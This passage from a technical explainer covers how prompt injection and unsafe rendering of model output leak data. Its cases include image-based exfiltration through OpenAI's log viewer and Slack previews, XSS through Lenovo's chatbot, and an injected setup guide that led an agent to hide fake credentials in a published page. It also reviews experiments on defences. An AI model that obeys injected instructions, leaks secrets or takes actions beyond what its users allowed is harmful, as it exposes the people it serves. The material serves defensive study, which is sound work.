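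Structural checks in the application would have failed in the same way. The application could strip images from the response, display it as plain text or use a strict CSP, but OpenAI's log would still hold the original. A successful check can make the leak more likely. PromptArmor shows an answer from the search assistant Perplexity that was almost empty after the software removed an image. A user might well give such an answer a thumbs-down, which could prompt a developer to look it up in the log.

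The same fault affected the screens where developers preview chatbots and agents they are building on OpenAI's platform, and a starter application that OpenAI gives them. The security company Rapid7 lists a similar flaw, CVE-2026-14898, in OpenAI's Codex app for macOS, which also loaded outside images from the model's responses. Rapid7 knows of no attacks that used the flaw.

PromptArmor reported the flaw in the log viewer on 17 November 2025 through Bugcrowd, which receives security reports for OpenAI. PromptArmor sent steps for reproducing the leak and answered questions on three more days. Bugcrowd closed the report as "not applicable" on 4 December, so PromptArmor published its findings. Red Hot Cyber's *OpenAI API Logs Vulnerability Exposed* (2026) covered them on 22 January, and OpenAI reopened the report the same day. OpenAI said it hadn't seen the original report because Bugcrowd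 had handled it. It confirmed the flaw and said it was working on a fix. PromptArmor's article still describes the flaw as unpatched.

A tool that checks bank customers has to process their details, and only OpenAI can change how its log viewer displays the tool's responses. The closure is easier to understand if one thinks developers are responsible for the private data they send to OpenAI. The leak is also less dangerous than one that happens as soon as the model answers, because a developer has to open the right log entry first.

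### Who should make the check

The agent's developer can remove dangerous elements before the text is sent or stored, or send the message as plain text. Alternatively, the maker of each program that displays the message can block outside requests from it. The table shows how each remedy would probably have worked in these cases.

| Remedy | Cowork's messages | Slack previews | OpenAI's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
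| Remove outside addresses first | Stops the leak | Stops the leak | Too late, unless OpenAI does it |
| Send as plain text | Stops images, but perhaps not previews | No effect | No effect |
| Block outside requests in the display | Stops the leak | Stops the leak | Stops the leak |

Removing an element early protects every program that later receives the text, including ones the developer doesn't know about. But the code has to recognise everything that any of those programs might treat as an address. Recognising what a single renderer treats as an address is easier, and Copilot's link remover failed even at that. A filter that removes Markdown images and links may leave a bare web address, which Slack will fetch.

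Early removal also destroys evidence. If the shop stores only the cleaned draft, its developers can't see what the injection made the agent write. The shop could keep the original in a separate log that displays everything as plain text. GitHub's writing job records the addresses it removes, and that record also needs to be displayed as plain text.

Plain text is the simplest remedy for email. Each email has a label that marks its contents as plain text or HTML, and in plain text an image element is only a line of characters. The sender sets this label, so Microsoft could use the plain-text label for every email that Cowork sends without approval. The user would lose tables and bold type, which matters for a weekly report but hardly at all for a short reminder. However, many chat applications and some mail programs still turn plain web addresses into links, and a chat application may then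 fetch them for a preview.

A check in the display works even on text that nobody has cleaned, which is why a log viewer needs one. But every display needs its own check. OpenAI already checked addresses in ChatGPT when PromptArmor reported the log viewer, but that check didn't protect a developer reading logs on another OpenAI site. Blocking outside requests also affects people who don't use agents. If Outlook refused all outside images, newsletters would lose their pictures, and if Slack stopped previewing links posted by apps, many harmless automated notices would lose their previews.

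PromptArmor says chat applications should offer a setting for link previews, and agent developers should use it or pass the choice on to their users. It would also like chat applications to let people turn previews off for a particular chat or channel. The shop could then disable them in the channel where its agent posts and keep them for conversations between employees. This would also cover any new agent added to that channel, even if its developer had forgotten the setting.

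The shop has fewer choices when another company holds its logs. Until the log viewer is safe, the shop's developers can set their browsers to block all images on that site, including legitimate ones.

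## Scripts and web pages written by a model

A script in a draft can do more harm than an outside image, which sends out only the data in its address. On the shop's review screen, the script would run in the employee's logged-in session, so it could read other customers' messages and send replies in the employee's name.

Code can get into a page in three main ways. A script element holds code for the browser to run. An event attribute attaches code to another element, such as a picture or a button, and the browser runs it when something happens to that element. A link can have a `javascript:` address, which runs code when somebody clicks it. Developers sometimes test only with script elements. When a page inserts HTML through `innerHTML`, a common method, browsers ignore script elements but still run event attributes, so the page can pass that test and still be unsafe.

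### Lenovo's support chatbot

Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an attack on Lena, a GPT-4 chatbot on Lenovo's website. The researchers sent one message of about 400 characters that asked about a laptop and got Lena to answer in HTML containing an event attribute.

Lenovo's server saved the answer in the conversation history with the code intact. At first the code ran only in the browser of the person chatting with Lena. But a customer could ask for a human, and when a support employee opened the conversation, the code ran again in the employee's browser and sent the employee's session cookies to an outside server. The researchers warned that an attacker could use those cookies to enter the support system without a password and perhaps read other customers' chats.

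According to Cybernews, Lenovo didn't sanitize the customer's message or Lena's answer, its server didn't verify the chatbot's output, and the page ran unverified code and loaded content from any site. Cleaning the customer's message is probably the weakest fix, since a model can write HTML from a description in plain words. Lenovo could also have used a standard setting that stops scripts from reading the cookies. That would have prevented the theft, but a script could still have acted through the employee's open page.

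According to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo's customer service AI chatbot*, the researchers reported the flaw on 22 July 2025, and Lenovo acknowledged it on 6 August and had dealt with it by 18 August. Lenovo said it had taken corrective action but didn't explain what it had changed.

### Escaping the whole answer

A chatbot that answers questions about laptops hardly needs HTML, so the simplest repair is to escape everything it writes.

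When the model's text goes between two tags, replacing less-than signs and ampersands is enough. Inside an attribute, the software also has to replace quotation marks, because a quotation mark could end the attribute early and let the text start a new one. For a link's address, the software also has to check that the address starts with `https:` or another permitted protocol, because a `javascript:` address may contain none of these characters and escaping would leave it unchanged.

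### Parsing the HTML and keeping what is on a list

Escaping everything also disables bold type, lists and links. A sanitizer can keep them. Vance, in *Improper AI Output Handling*, tells developers to treat HTML from a model like anything a user typed, and to sanitize it before putting it in a page. A good sanitizer works in four steps:

1. It parses the HTML into a tree of elements.
2. It removes every element whose tag isn't on its allowlist.
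3. It removes every attribute that isn't on the allowlist, and checks the protocol of any address that remains.
4. It passes the cleaned tree, or HTML made from it, to the page.

Some programs just delete the word "script" from the text instead. Suppose a draft contains these three harmless lines:

```
<p>Your <b>description</b> matches the oak table.</p>
<p onclick="showSizes()">See the sizes.</p>
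<script>showChart()</script>
```

Deleting the word produces this:

```
<p>Your <b>deion</b> matches the oak table.</p>
<p onclick="showSizes()">See the sizes.</p>
<>showChart()</>
```

The script element no longer works, but the customer's "description" has become a "deion", and the event attribute still runs when someone clicks the second line. A sanitizer that allows only paragraphs and bold type, without attributes, produces this:

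```
<p>Your <b>description</b> matches the oak table.</p>
<p>See the sizes.</p>
```

In the tree, "description" is ordinary text, so the sanitizer doesn't compare it with the list of tags. It removes `onclick` because it isn't on the list of allowed attributes, and would remove a new event attribute for the same reason.

The sanitizer has to parse HTML as the browser does. Browsers repair badly formed HTML, for example by adding a missing closing tag, and a sanitizer that repairs it differently may approve a different page from the one the browser builds. Copilot's link remover failed because of a similar mismatch in parsing Markdown. The shop should use an existing, well-maintained sanitizer, preferably one that relies on the browser's own parser.

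### Sanitizing after the Markdown conversion

If the model writes Markdown, the sanitizer has to run after the converter has produced HTML. In Markdown, an address in angle brackets, such as `<https://example.com/sizes>`, becomes a link. An HTML sanitizer that ran first would treat it as an unknown tag and delete it.

Sanitizing Markdown before converting it to HTML is dangerous. A Markdown link with a `javascript:` address contains no HTML tags, so the sanitizer leaves it unchanged. Unless the converter has its own check, it then turns the text into a working link. Later edits to the HTML, such as highlighting search terms, can also undo the sanitizer's work, so the sanitizer should run last.

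Cybernews recommends sanitizing content before storing it. That protects other programs that read the history, but the shop should still sanitize each conversation when displaying it. Otherwise a message saved before the repair could run its code the next time an employee opened it.

### A policy that refuses scripts

A content security policy can stop code that the sanitizer missed. If the policy bans inline code, the browser won't run scripts written into the page, event attributes or `javascript:` addresses.

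The shop's own scripts then have to come from separate files or carry a nonce. A nonce is a random value that the server generates each time it sends the page and puts in the policy and in its own script tags. The model finished the draft before the server generated the nonce, so it couldn't have copied the right value into a script. This protection fails if the shop's software adds the nonce to every script tag, including those in the draft.

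Nonces don't cover event attributes, so developers have to rewrite any buttons on their own pages that use these attributes. Some avoid this by adding `'unsafe-inline'` to the policy, which also permits inline code from the model if the policy has no nonce. Cybernews recommends moving event handlers and scripts into external files.

The table compares the three defences, using the sanitizer from the example.

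| What the draft contains | Escape everything | Sanitizer | CSP that bans inline code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script element | Shows it as text | Removes it | Doesn't run it |
| Event attribute | Shows it as text | Removes it | Doesn't run it |
| Link with a `javascript:` address | Shows it as text | Removes the link | Doesn't run the code |
| Form asking for a password | Shows it as text | Removes the form | Displays the form |
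| False refund promise | Displays it | Displays it | Displays it |

A separate CSP entry can restrict where forms send their contents, but it doesn't stop a form from appearing. The sanitizer should therefore be the main defense, with the CSP as a second layer.

### OWASP's guidance

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has a list of the ten main risks in applications that use language models. One entry, *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, covers applications that pass a model's output to another component without enough checking. It advises developers to treat the model as they would any other user, because anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output.

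Besides web pages, the entry warns about output that becomes a system command, a database query, a file path or part of an email. It recommends encoding output for its destination, using parameterised queries for databases, setting a strict CSP, and logging outputs to detect unusual patterns. The encoding must match the destination because escaping a less-than sign for HTML, for example, doesn't stop a malicious database query.

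In the August 2026 edition, the entry fell from fifth place to tenth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP used incident records in the ranking for the first time. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. The records counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote among practitioners counted for the rest. Invicti thinks the entry fell because other risks have become more urgent, not because this one has shrunk.

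The OWASP entry has grown to include displays that automatically fetch outside resources, which is how data left Copilot, Superhuman and OpenAI's log viewer. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) says it also covers insecure code written by programming assistants. OWASP puts output that is merely wrong under a separate risk, Misinformation. This division is close to the one between structural and semantic checks.

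Terminals, the text windows in which programmers type commands, need a separate check. They respond to control sequences, special characters that change how text appears. According to MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, these sequences can also clear the screen or display a fake prompt, and some terminals can be made to run code. If the shop's developers print a draft in a terminal, an HTML sanitizer and a CSP won't stop these sequences, so the software should remove the control characters or replace them with visible codes.

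OWASP (2026) quotes Steve Wilson, the list's founder, as saying that developers should assume AI will sometimes be fooled and put enforceable controls on what it can access and do. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man's *Artificial intelligence insecure output handling* goes further and tells organisations never to run a model's output automatically. That is sensible for a support desk, but some products are designed to run what a model writes.

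### Running generated pages in isolation

The shop's manager might ask an agent for an interactive chart of returned furniture. Removing the chart's scripts would stop it from being interactive. Anthropic's artifacts are pages of this kind that Claude writes, such as dashboards and small tools. OpenAI's Canvas can also run applications that ChatGPT writes.

The usual solution is to put the generated page in a frame, which is a page displayed inside another page. Browsers normally prevent a script from one origin (the combination of protocol, domain and port) from reading the contents or saved data of a page from another. If the developer also adds a `sandbox` setting to the frame and allows scripts but no other exceptions, the browser gives the generated page a temporary origin of its own. Its scripts can then run but can't use the surrounding page's session.

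A plain sandboxed frame also prevents the page from keeping cookies or saved data, which a journal or a task tracker would need. assistant-ui's *Safe Content Frame* describes a workaround that gives each generated page its own subdomain. Subdomains can normally share cookies, so the developers registered the parent domain on the Public Suffix List, which browsers use to decide where one site ends and another begins. Browsers then treat each generated page as a separate site with its own storage.

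Anthropic uses both methods. Willison's *How Anthropic built Artifacts* quotes its developers as saying in 2024 that they put artifacts in sandboxed frames, kept them in a separate browser process from the user's Claude session, and set a strict CSP. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Artifacts* reports that each web artifact now has its own subdomain of claudeusercontent.com, so artifacts can't read each other's data.

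### Limiting what a generated page can send

Isolation protects the user's session but not the data in the page. If Claude builds the chart from customer records, a malicious script in the chart can read those records without leaving its frame, so the network rules have to stop the script from sending them out.

*Anthropic Brings Live Shareable Artifacts to Claude Code* reports that when artifacts made by Anthropic's programming agent launched in June 2026, their content security policy (CSP) blocked all outside scripts, fonts and style sheets. The current rules are looser, and Anthropic's *Share session output as artifacts* says a page can load fonts from Google and scripts from five public sites that distribute program libraries. The CSP still blocks all outside images, and scripts can open connections only to the page's own origin and Google's font servers.

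Anyone can publish a library on some of those five sites, so a page could load an attacker's script. This gives the attacker little new ability, because Claude can already write any script into the page, and the same policy restricts both loaded and written scripts. A request to one of the sites could carry data in its URL, but the attacker would need some way to see the request.

Pluto Security tested the restrictions with a page that used five methods to try to contact an outside server, including an image and several kinds of script request. The browser blocked all five, and the server recorded nothing. The policy Pluto published doesn't include the five library sites, so the test probably took place before they were added.

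A script can also try to leak data by navigating its own frame to an outside address that contains the data. The rules for images and connections don't cover this navigation, and Pluto's five tests didn't include it. A developer building a similar product should set a CSP on the surrounding page that lists which addresses its frames may open.

Developers without a separate domain can put the policy in a tag at the top of the generated page. Willison (2026), in *Can JavaScript Escape a CSP Meta Tag Inside an Iframe?*, used scripts to remove the tag, change it and replace the whole document in Chromium and Firefox, and the policy stayed in force each time. The developer's own code has to insert the tag before any text from the model, because the browser applies the policy only to content that comes after the tag.

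OpenAI leaves more of the decision to the user. Canvas asks for consent when an application tries to communicate unexpectedly. Willison has built a similar tool, which reports a blocked request and lets the user add its domain to an allowlist. Asking the user lets a weather chart fetch live data, which a fixed policy would block. But the user has to judge whether a request is part of the chart or a leak, and approving a whole domain has the same problems as Superhuman's list.

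Anthropic provides live data through connectors, which link Claude to apps such as Slack and Google Calendar. The page sends its request to claude.ai, which gets the viewer's permission and then makes the call with the viewer's account. The page never receives the account's credentials. When a colleague without a calendar connector opened Pluto's test page, they couldn't reach the author's calendar.

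The page's CSP doesn't restrict these calls, because claude.ai makes them. A viewer who lets a page read a calendar and post in Slack is relying on the page not to post calendar entries there. Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?* explains that viewers can turn off individual tools, and that artifacts can't use any tool that requires approval for each action.

### Secrets in a published page

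Pluto Security found a way to get private data into an artifact that someone might later share. It put hidden instructions in a software vendor's setup guide and asked the agent to follow the guide. In 10 of 85 attempts, the agent copied the contents of a local file of fake credentials into a part of the page that never appears on screen, and published the page.

The page could expose the credentials without contacting an attacker's server. New artifacts are private, and Pluto found no way for the agent to make one public through the publishing request. But an employee who shared the page with colleagues or by public link would also share the credentials, without seeing them.

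Anthropic's server strictly checked the format of the publishing request and rejected any field it didn't recognise, but it didn't check the HTML inside. When Pluto replaced the page's contents on the way to the server, the server published the replacement. Claude's instructions forbid publishing things like fake invoices or pages that impersonate a company, but Pluto found no rule in them against publishing the author's own secrets.

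A person may not catch the problem either. Anthropic says Claude Code normally publishes a new artifact without asking when the user has typed a prompt. Claude Cowork did ask in Pluto's tests, but the model wrote the description the user had to approve. In one run that included hidden values, the description mentioned only a status page for the company's services.

Before the page is published, ordinary code could compare all of it, including the parts that don't appear on screen, with the values in the user's credential files. This would have caught credentials copied unchanged, as long as the program could read the files, but an attacker could evade the check by injecting an instruction to encode them first. It is safer to keep those files away from an agent that publishes pages, and Pluto recommends controlling access to them for that reason.

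## Experiments that measure what the checks stop

To measure how often a check stops attacks, researchers run many attacks with and without it and count the successes. A published breach proves only that an attack can get past the check. Researchers also need to count the legitimate tasks the agent completes, because a check that blocked everything would stop every attack but also keep the agent from doing its work.

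### Silent Egress

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) measured how often a malicious web page could make an agent send out a secret. They used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, on their own machine. In every run, the user asked the agent to summarize a page that contained instructions to send the secret to the attacker's server. The agent's software fetched the page and gave its text to the model, which already had the secret in its context.

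The researchers put these instructions in the page's title, its description (which people don't normally see), its body or the text of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, and the instructions asked for the secret either whole or in four fragments. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, and the agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). It never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages.

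In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final reply looked harmless. A check on the reply alone would have missed nearly all of these leaks, because the agent had already sent the data out in a web request. If the shop's agent can fetch pages while drafting, the shop has to check its web requests as well as the draft.

The researchers deliberately made the attack easy by placing the secret in the context and giving the model very few instructions of its own, so the 88% isn't an estimate for commercial products. They argue that more capable models might obey a malicious page more reliably, but they tested only this model.

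They then tested several defences, running each one 30 times against the same version of the attack. That version put the instructions in the body of the page, used no redirects and sent the secret whole.

| Defence | Runs with an attempt to send data | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the model's instructions | 20 | 20 |
| Delimiters around the page's text | 30 | 30 |
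| Warning and delimiters | 17 | 17 |
| Domain allowlist | 30 | 0 |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 25 | 0 |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 7 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0 | 0 |
| All of the above | 0 | 0 |

Even with a warning to the model never to follow instructions from web content, 67% of the runs leaked. Delimiters marking the page's text as untrusted made no difference. Combining the two gave 17 leaks instead of 20, a difference small enough to be chance.

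### What zero leaks in 30 runs can show

If a defence lets through a share p of attacks, the probability of seeing no leak in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 30 runs, this probability stays above 5% until p reaches about 9.5%, so a defence that fails almost one time in ten could still produce a perfect score. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the researchers would need about 300 runs without a leak.

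Repeating the domain allowlist test would add little, because the program compares each address with four permitted domains and always gives the same answer for the same address. The researchers chose an attacker's domain that was clearly not one of the four, so the test confirms that the code works. It doesn't cover an attacker who finds a permitted site that will pass on the data, as researchers did with the lists at Salesforce and Superhuman. Lan and colleagues mention this danger in their discussion. An experiment could measure it by varying the destination.

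The filter for suspicious addresses had an even easier test. It blocks numeric addresses, certain domain endings and any path that contains one of five words. One of those words, "collect", was in the path of the attacker's address. A real attacker could rename the path. The paper calls this filter "redirect detection", but the version of the attack used to test it had no redirects.

The word filter was tested on only seven attempts, so its true failure rate could be as high as 35%. The filter for random-looking values was tested on none, so its zero failures are not evidence that it can block anything.

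It is also unclear why the attempts fell. Both filters run after the model has written an address, so they shouldn't affect how often it tries to send one. The researchers suggest that the model avoids random-looking values while the filter is on, but they don't describe how it could know the filter is there. For the word filter, they suggest that the model sometimes re-encoded the secret, so the filter didn't trigger. Those requests would have reached the attacker, yet the table shows no leaks.

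The filter for random-looking values is probably weak. It blocks values of more than ten characters whose Shannon entropy is above 4 bits per character. Shannon entropy is higher when a text uses many different characters about equally often. A 16-character value can have at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits per character, so the filter never blocks values of 16 characters or fewer. The paper's 20-character example key scores about 3.85 bits, so it would get through too.

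The results for fragments contain an error. The paper defines Leak@k as the share of runs in which at least one of the first k requests contains sensitive data. The first three requests include the first one, so Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1. But the paper reports a Leak@1 of 26.3% and a Leak@3 of 15.8% for attacks in fragments. Either a figure is wrong or the researchers didn't calculate Leak@k as they defined it. This casts doubt on the paper's claim that fragments reduce leakage in the first request by 73%.

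Regardless of that definition, the agent contacted the attacker's server in 238 of 240 runs when the page contained a request for the whole secret, and in 185 of 240 when the request was for fragments.

Lan and colleagues didn't measure how many legitimate requests each defence would block. An allowlist of four domains would stop most ordinary web browsing.

### Scam addresses in generated code

A model can also produce a harmful web address when nobody has attacked it. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who asked in November 2024 for a program to buy cryptocurrency. The program sent the private key of the user's wallet to a scam site, and the user lost about $2,500. The scammers had spread documentation for their site across popular developer platforms, where it could get into a model's training data.

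To find out how common this is, the researchers collected the 28,570 pages they could still read from two databases of known scam sites. Language models turned these pages into ordinary programming requests, and four models from 2024 wrote the programs. Software extracted every web address from the programs and looked it up in three services that identify malicious sites. On average, 4.2% of the programs contained an address that at least one service flagged. The rate for ordinary programming is probably lower, since every request was based on a scam page.

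The researchers then selected 1,377 requests on which all four models had failed, and gave them to seven models released in 2025.

| Model | Requests that produced a malicious address | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 45.6% | 0.2% |
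| DeepSeek Chat v3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% |

The rates are high partly because the requests were chosen to be difficult. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best largely because it refused so often. Of the answers it completed, 22.3% contained a malicious address, compared with 24.7% for GPT-5, and that difference could be due to chance. About a quarter of the requests named a scam site, so a model could have copied the address from the request. Without those requests, the rates hardly change, ranging from 13.8% to 48.8%.

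General guardrails, models that classify text as harmful or harmless, missed almost all of these programs. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails detected at most 0.7% for any model. OpenAI's Moderation API flagged none of 3,452 malicious outputs, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. A program that contacts a scam site can look just like one that contacts a legitimate service, so its text may contain nothing for a guardrail to flag.

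The researchers also gave GPT-4o a web search tool and told it to check the safety of every address it used. This reduced its rate from 50.0% to 29.4%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that providers should extract each address from generated code and look it up in a reputation service before the user receives the program. This is a structural check with a denylist. Their experiment can't measure how well it would work, because they used the same services to decide which addresses were malicious, so the check would catch every address they counted. It would still miss scam sites that the services hadn't yet identified. Coverage also differs between lists, and the study led one major scam database to add 62 missing domains. The researchers don't report how often the services flag legitimate sites.

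OpenAI's public-index check wouldn't solve this problem, since a public index can include a scam site's pages. The shop's agent can avoid the problem with a short allowlist. A programming assistant has to suggest services that nobody has approved in advance, so checking links with a reputation service is a sensible addition. The software should send the service only the domain where possible, because a full address may contain private data.

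### Blocked attacks and completed tasks

Several studies test fixed rules on an agent's tool calls and count the attacks that succeed and the tasks the agent completes. Many use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, chat, travel and banking software, where the attacker's instructions are in the data the agent reads.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. A rule might let the agent send chat messages only to Alice. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more, but ordinary code checks every tool call against the rules. A second program determines whether a proposed change would allow anything new. If it would, the change needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect at once.

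On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In this test, the researchers approved every change automatically, to represent a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules and the changes, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes needed approval, so the reviewer's workload should be manageable.

AgentDojo's tasks suit this kind of defence because the agent can usually plan all its steps from the user's request. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only six AgentDojo tasks require a new plan partway through, and they wrote 60 tasks that all do. On a shopping site, for instance, an agent may discover only at the checkout that it has to log in first. They tested Progent and three other systems that restrict an agent's actions. The table shows how many of the 60 tasks each agent completed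 when nobody attacked it, and the share of 560 attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks | GPT-4o: attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 37.8% | 31 | 20.6% |
| DRIFT | 18 | 0.8% | 22 | 1.1% |
| Progent | 4 | 1.7% | 15 | 1.6% |
| Tool Filter | 5 | 4.2% | 1 | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0.0% | 0 | 0.0% |

CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any data, so the agent can't add a step that it discovers later. Tool Filter chooses the permitted tools at the start and often leaves out one that the agent will need. Progent can change its rules, but its mistakes accumulated over these longer tasks until it blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT also starts from a plan, but a second component can allow departures from it.

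The attack rates are low partly because these agents could do so little. An agent that can't use its tools can't carry out the attacker's instructions either. The difference between four and five completed tasks is too small to rank Progent against Tool Filter with GPT-4o, but the drop from 32 is far too large to be due to chance.

Cruder rules can make an agent complete far fewer tasks, even on AgentDojo. *CT0* (2026) tested a guard that used fixed text patterns against two attacks on each of 32 tasks. The guard reduced the successful attacks from 16 of 64 to none, but the agent completed its task in only 18 of the 64 attacked runs, compared with 42 without the guard. A guard that used a language model let two attacks through. When there was no attack, the agent completed 22 tasks with this second guard and 23 without it. The test used only two fixed attacks, so it shows little about how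 either guard would handle others.

Sending the shop's refund emails is more like AgentDojo's tasks, because the shop knows in advance which records and templates the agent needs. An assistant that handles whatever arrives in someone's inbox has work more like Li and colleagues' tasks, where strict rules are likely to block necessary work.

### Attackers who know the rules

Tests with a fixed attack text can make a defence look better than it is, since a real attacker would change the text until something worked. Shi and colleagues therefore tried three attacks designed for Progent. Progent uses a model to update its rules, and some of the attacks told that model to permit the attacker's tools. Even when every rule change was approved automatically, these attacks raised the attack success rate only slightly.

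*Bounded Agents* (2026) goes further by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model resists. Its rules forbid certain combinations of actions in one session, such as reading private data and then sending something outside. Of 609 attacks on AgentDojo, 18 succeeded, and none of those stole data. In 14 of the 18, the attacker used the same kind of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event, so a rule about kinds of action couldn't block one and allow the other.

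The rules reduced the share of completed tasks by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. In a direct comparison on the office tasks, Progent also lowered the completion rate. Its agent completed 88.5% of the tasks with handwritten rules, compared with 86.7% under the rules in *Bounded Agents* and 96.2% without any rules.

This approach depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. On another benchmark, the complete list blocked all data theft, but removing one pair of actions from it let 39.9% of the attempted thefts succeed. The rules also blocked 23 of 24 attacks that the researchers designed with full knowledge of the system. The other attack spread its steps over several sessions, while the rules applied to each session separately. ZombieAgent used a similar gap when it continued in a new ChatGPT conversation.

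Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, use the most demanding of these tests. They assume that the attacker controls every tool call and can fool any model that acts as a judge, then check whether the rules permit any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive a particular attack text is. They do assume that nobody has tampered with the model that writes the rules, which sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions.

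The system's rules can depend on what the agent has already done. If the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week, the agent must first fetch the list of transactions. It can then pay only a sender on that list, and only the amount received. A plain list of permitted tools would let a hijacked agent pay anyone any amount.

On AgentDojo, the rules blocked 93–95% of attacks, depending on the model, compared with 83–87% for a list of permitted tools. For Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, the researchers wrote attacks that misuse the tools the task needs. The rules blocked 65% of 212 such attacks, and the list blocked 32%.

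Most of the attacks that got past the checks depended on the meaning of the agent's output. These attacks made up 82% of the successes on AgentDojo, usually because the harm was in the text of a message or file.

With the rules, the agent completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without them. On a sample of Toolathlon tasks, it completed 43 of 80 instead of 45, a difference that could be due to chance. Writing the rules also took time, which raised the average for a Toolathlon task from 548 seconds to 679.

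False rejections were rare but hard to recover from. In 388 runs on AgentDojo, the rules blocked 54 calls, and the agent followed up with an allowed call in only 17 cases. Of the 20 runs with a blocked call, 11 failed. One rule required the name "London Luxury Hotel", which the user had typed, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Tiffany and colleagues return an explanation with each refusal, but an agent that needs to make one particular payment or send one particular email often has no other way to finish the task.

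*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates customers who try to talk a retail agent into breaking its policy, such as by sending a refund to an outside email address as a gift card without the required approval. The simulated customer can't see the policy and changes tactics when the agent refuses. The agent also has to complete any legitimate request that remains, so refusing everything counts as a failure.

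The two defences the researchers tested reduced failures by only 8–9% on average. They also didn't consistently improve a score that combines safe refusals with success on related legitimate requests. The shop could prevent the gift card refund with a narrower structural check. The refund tool would pay only to the original payment method or a gift card already on the account, unless the database contained an approval for another destination. The agent then couldn't make the payment even if it believed the customer's story.
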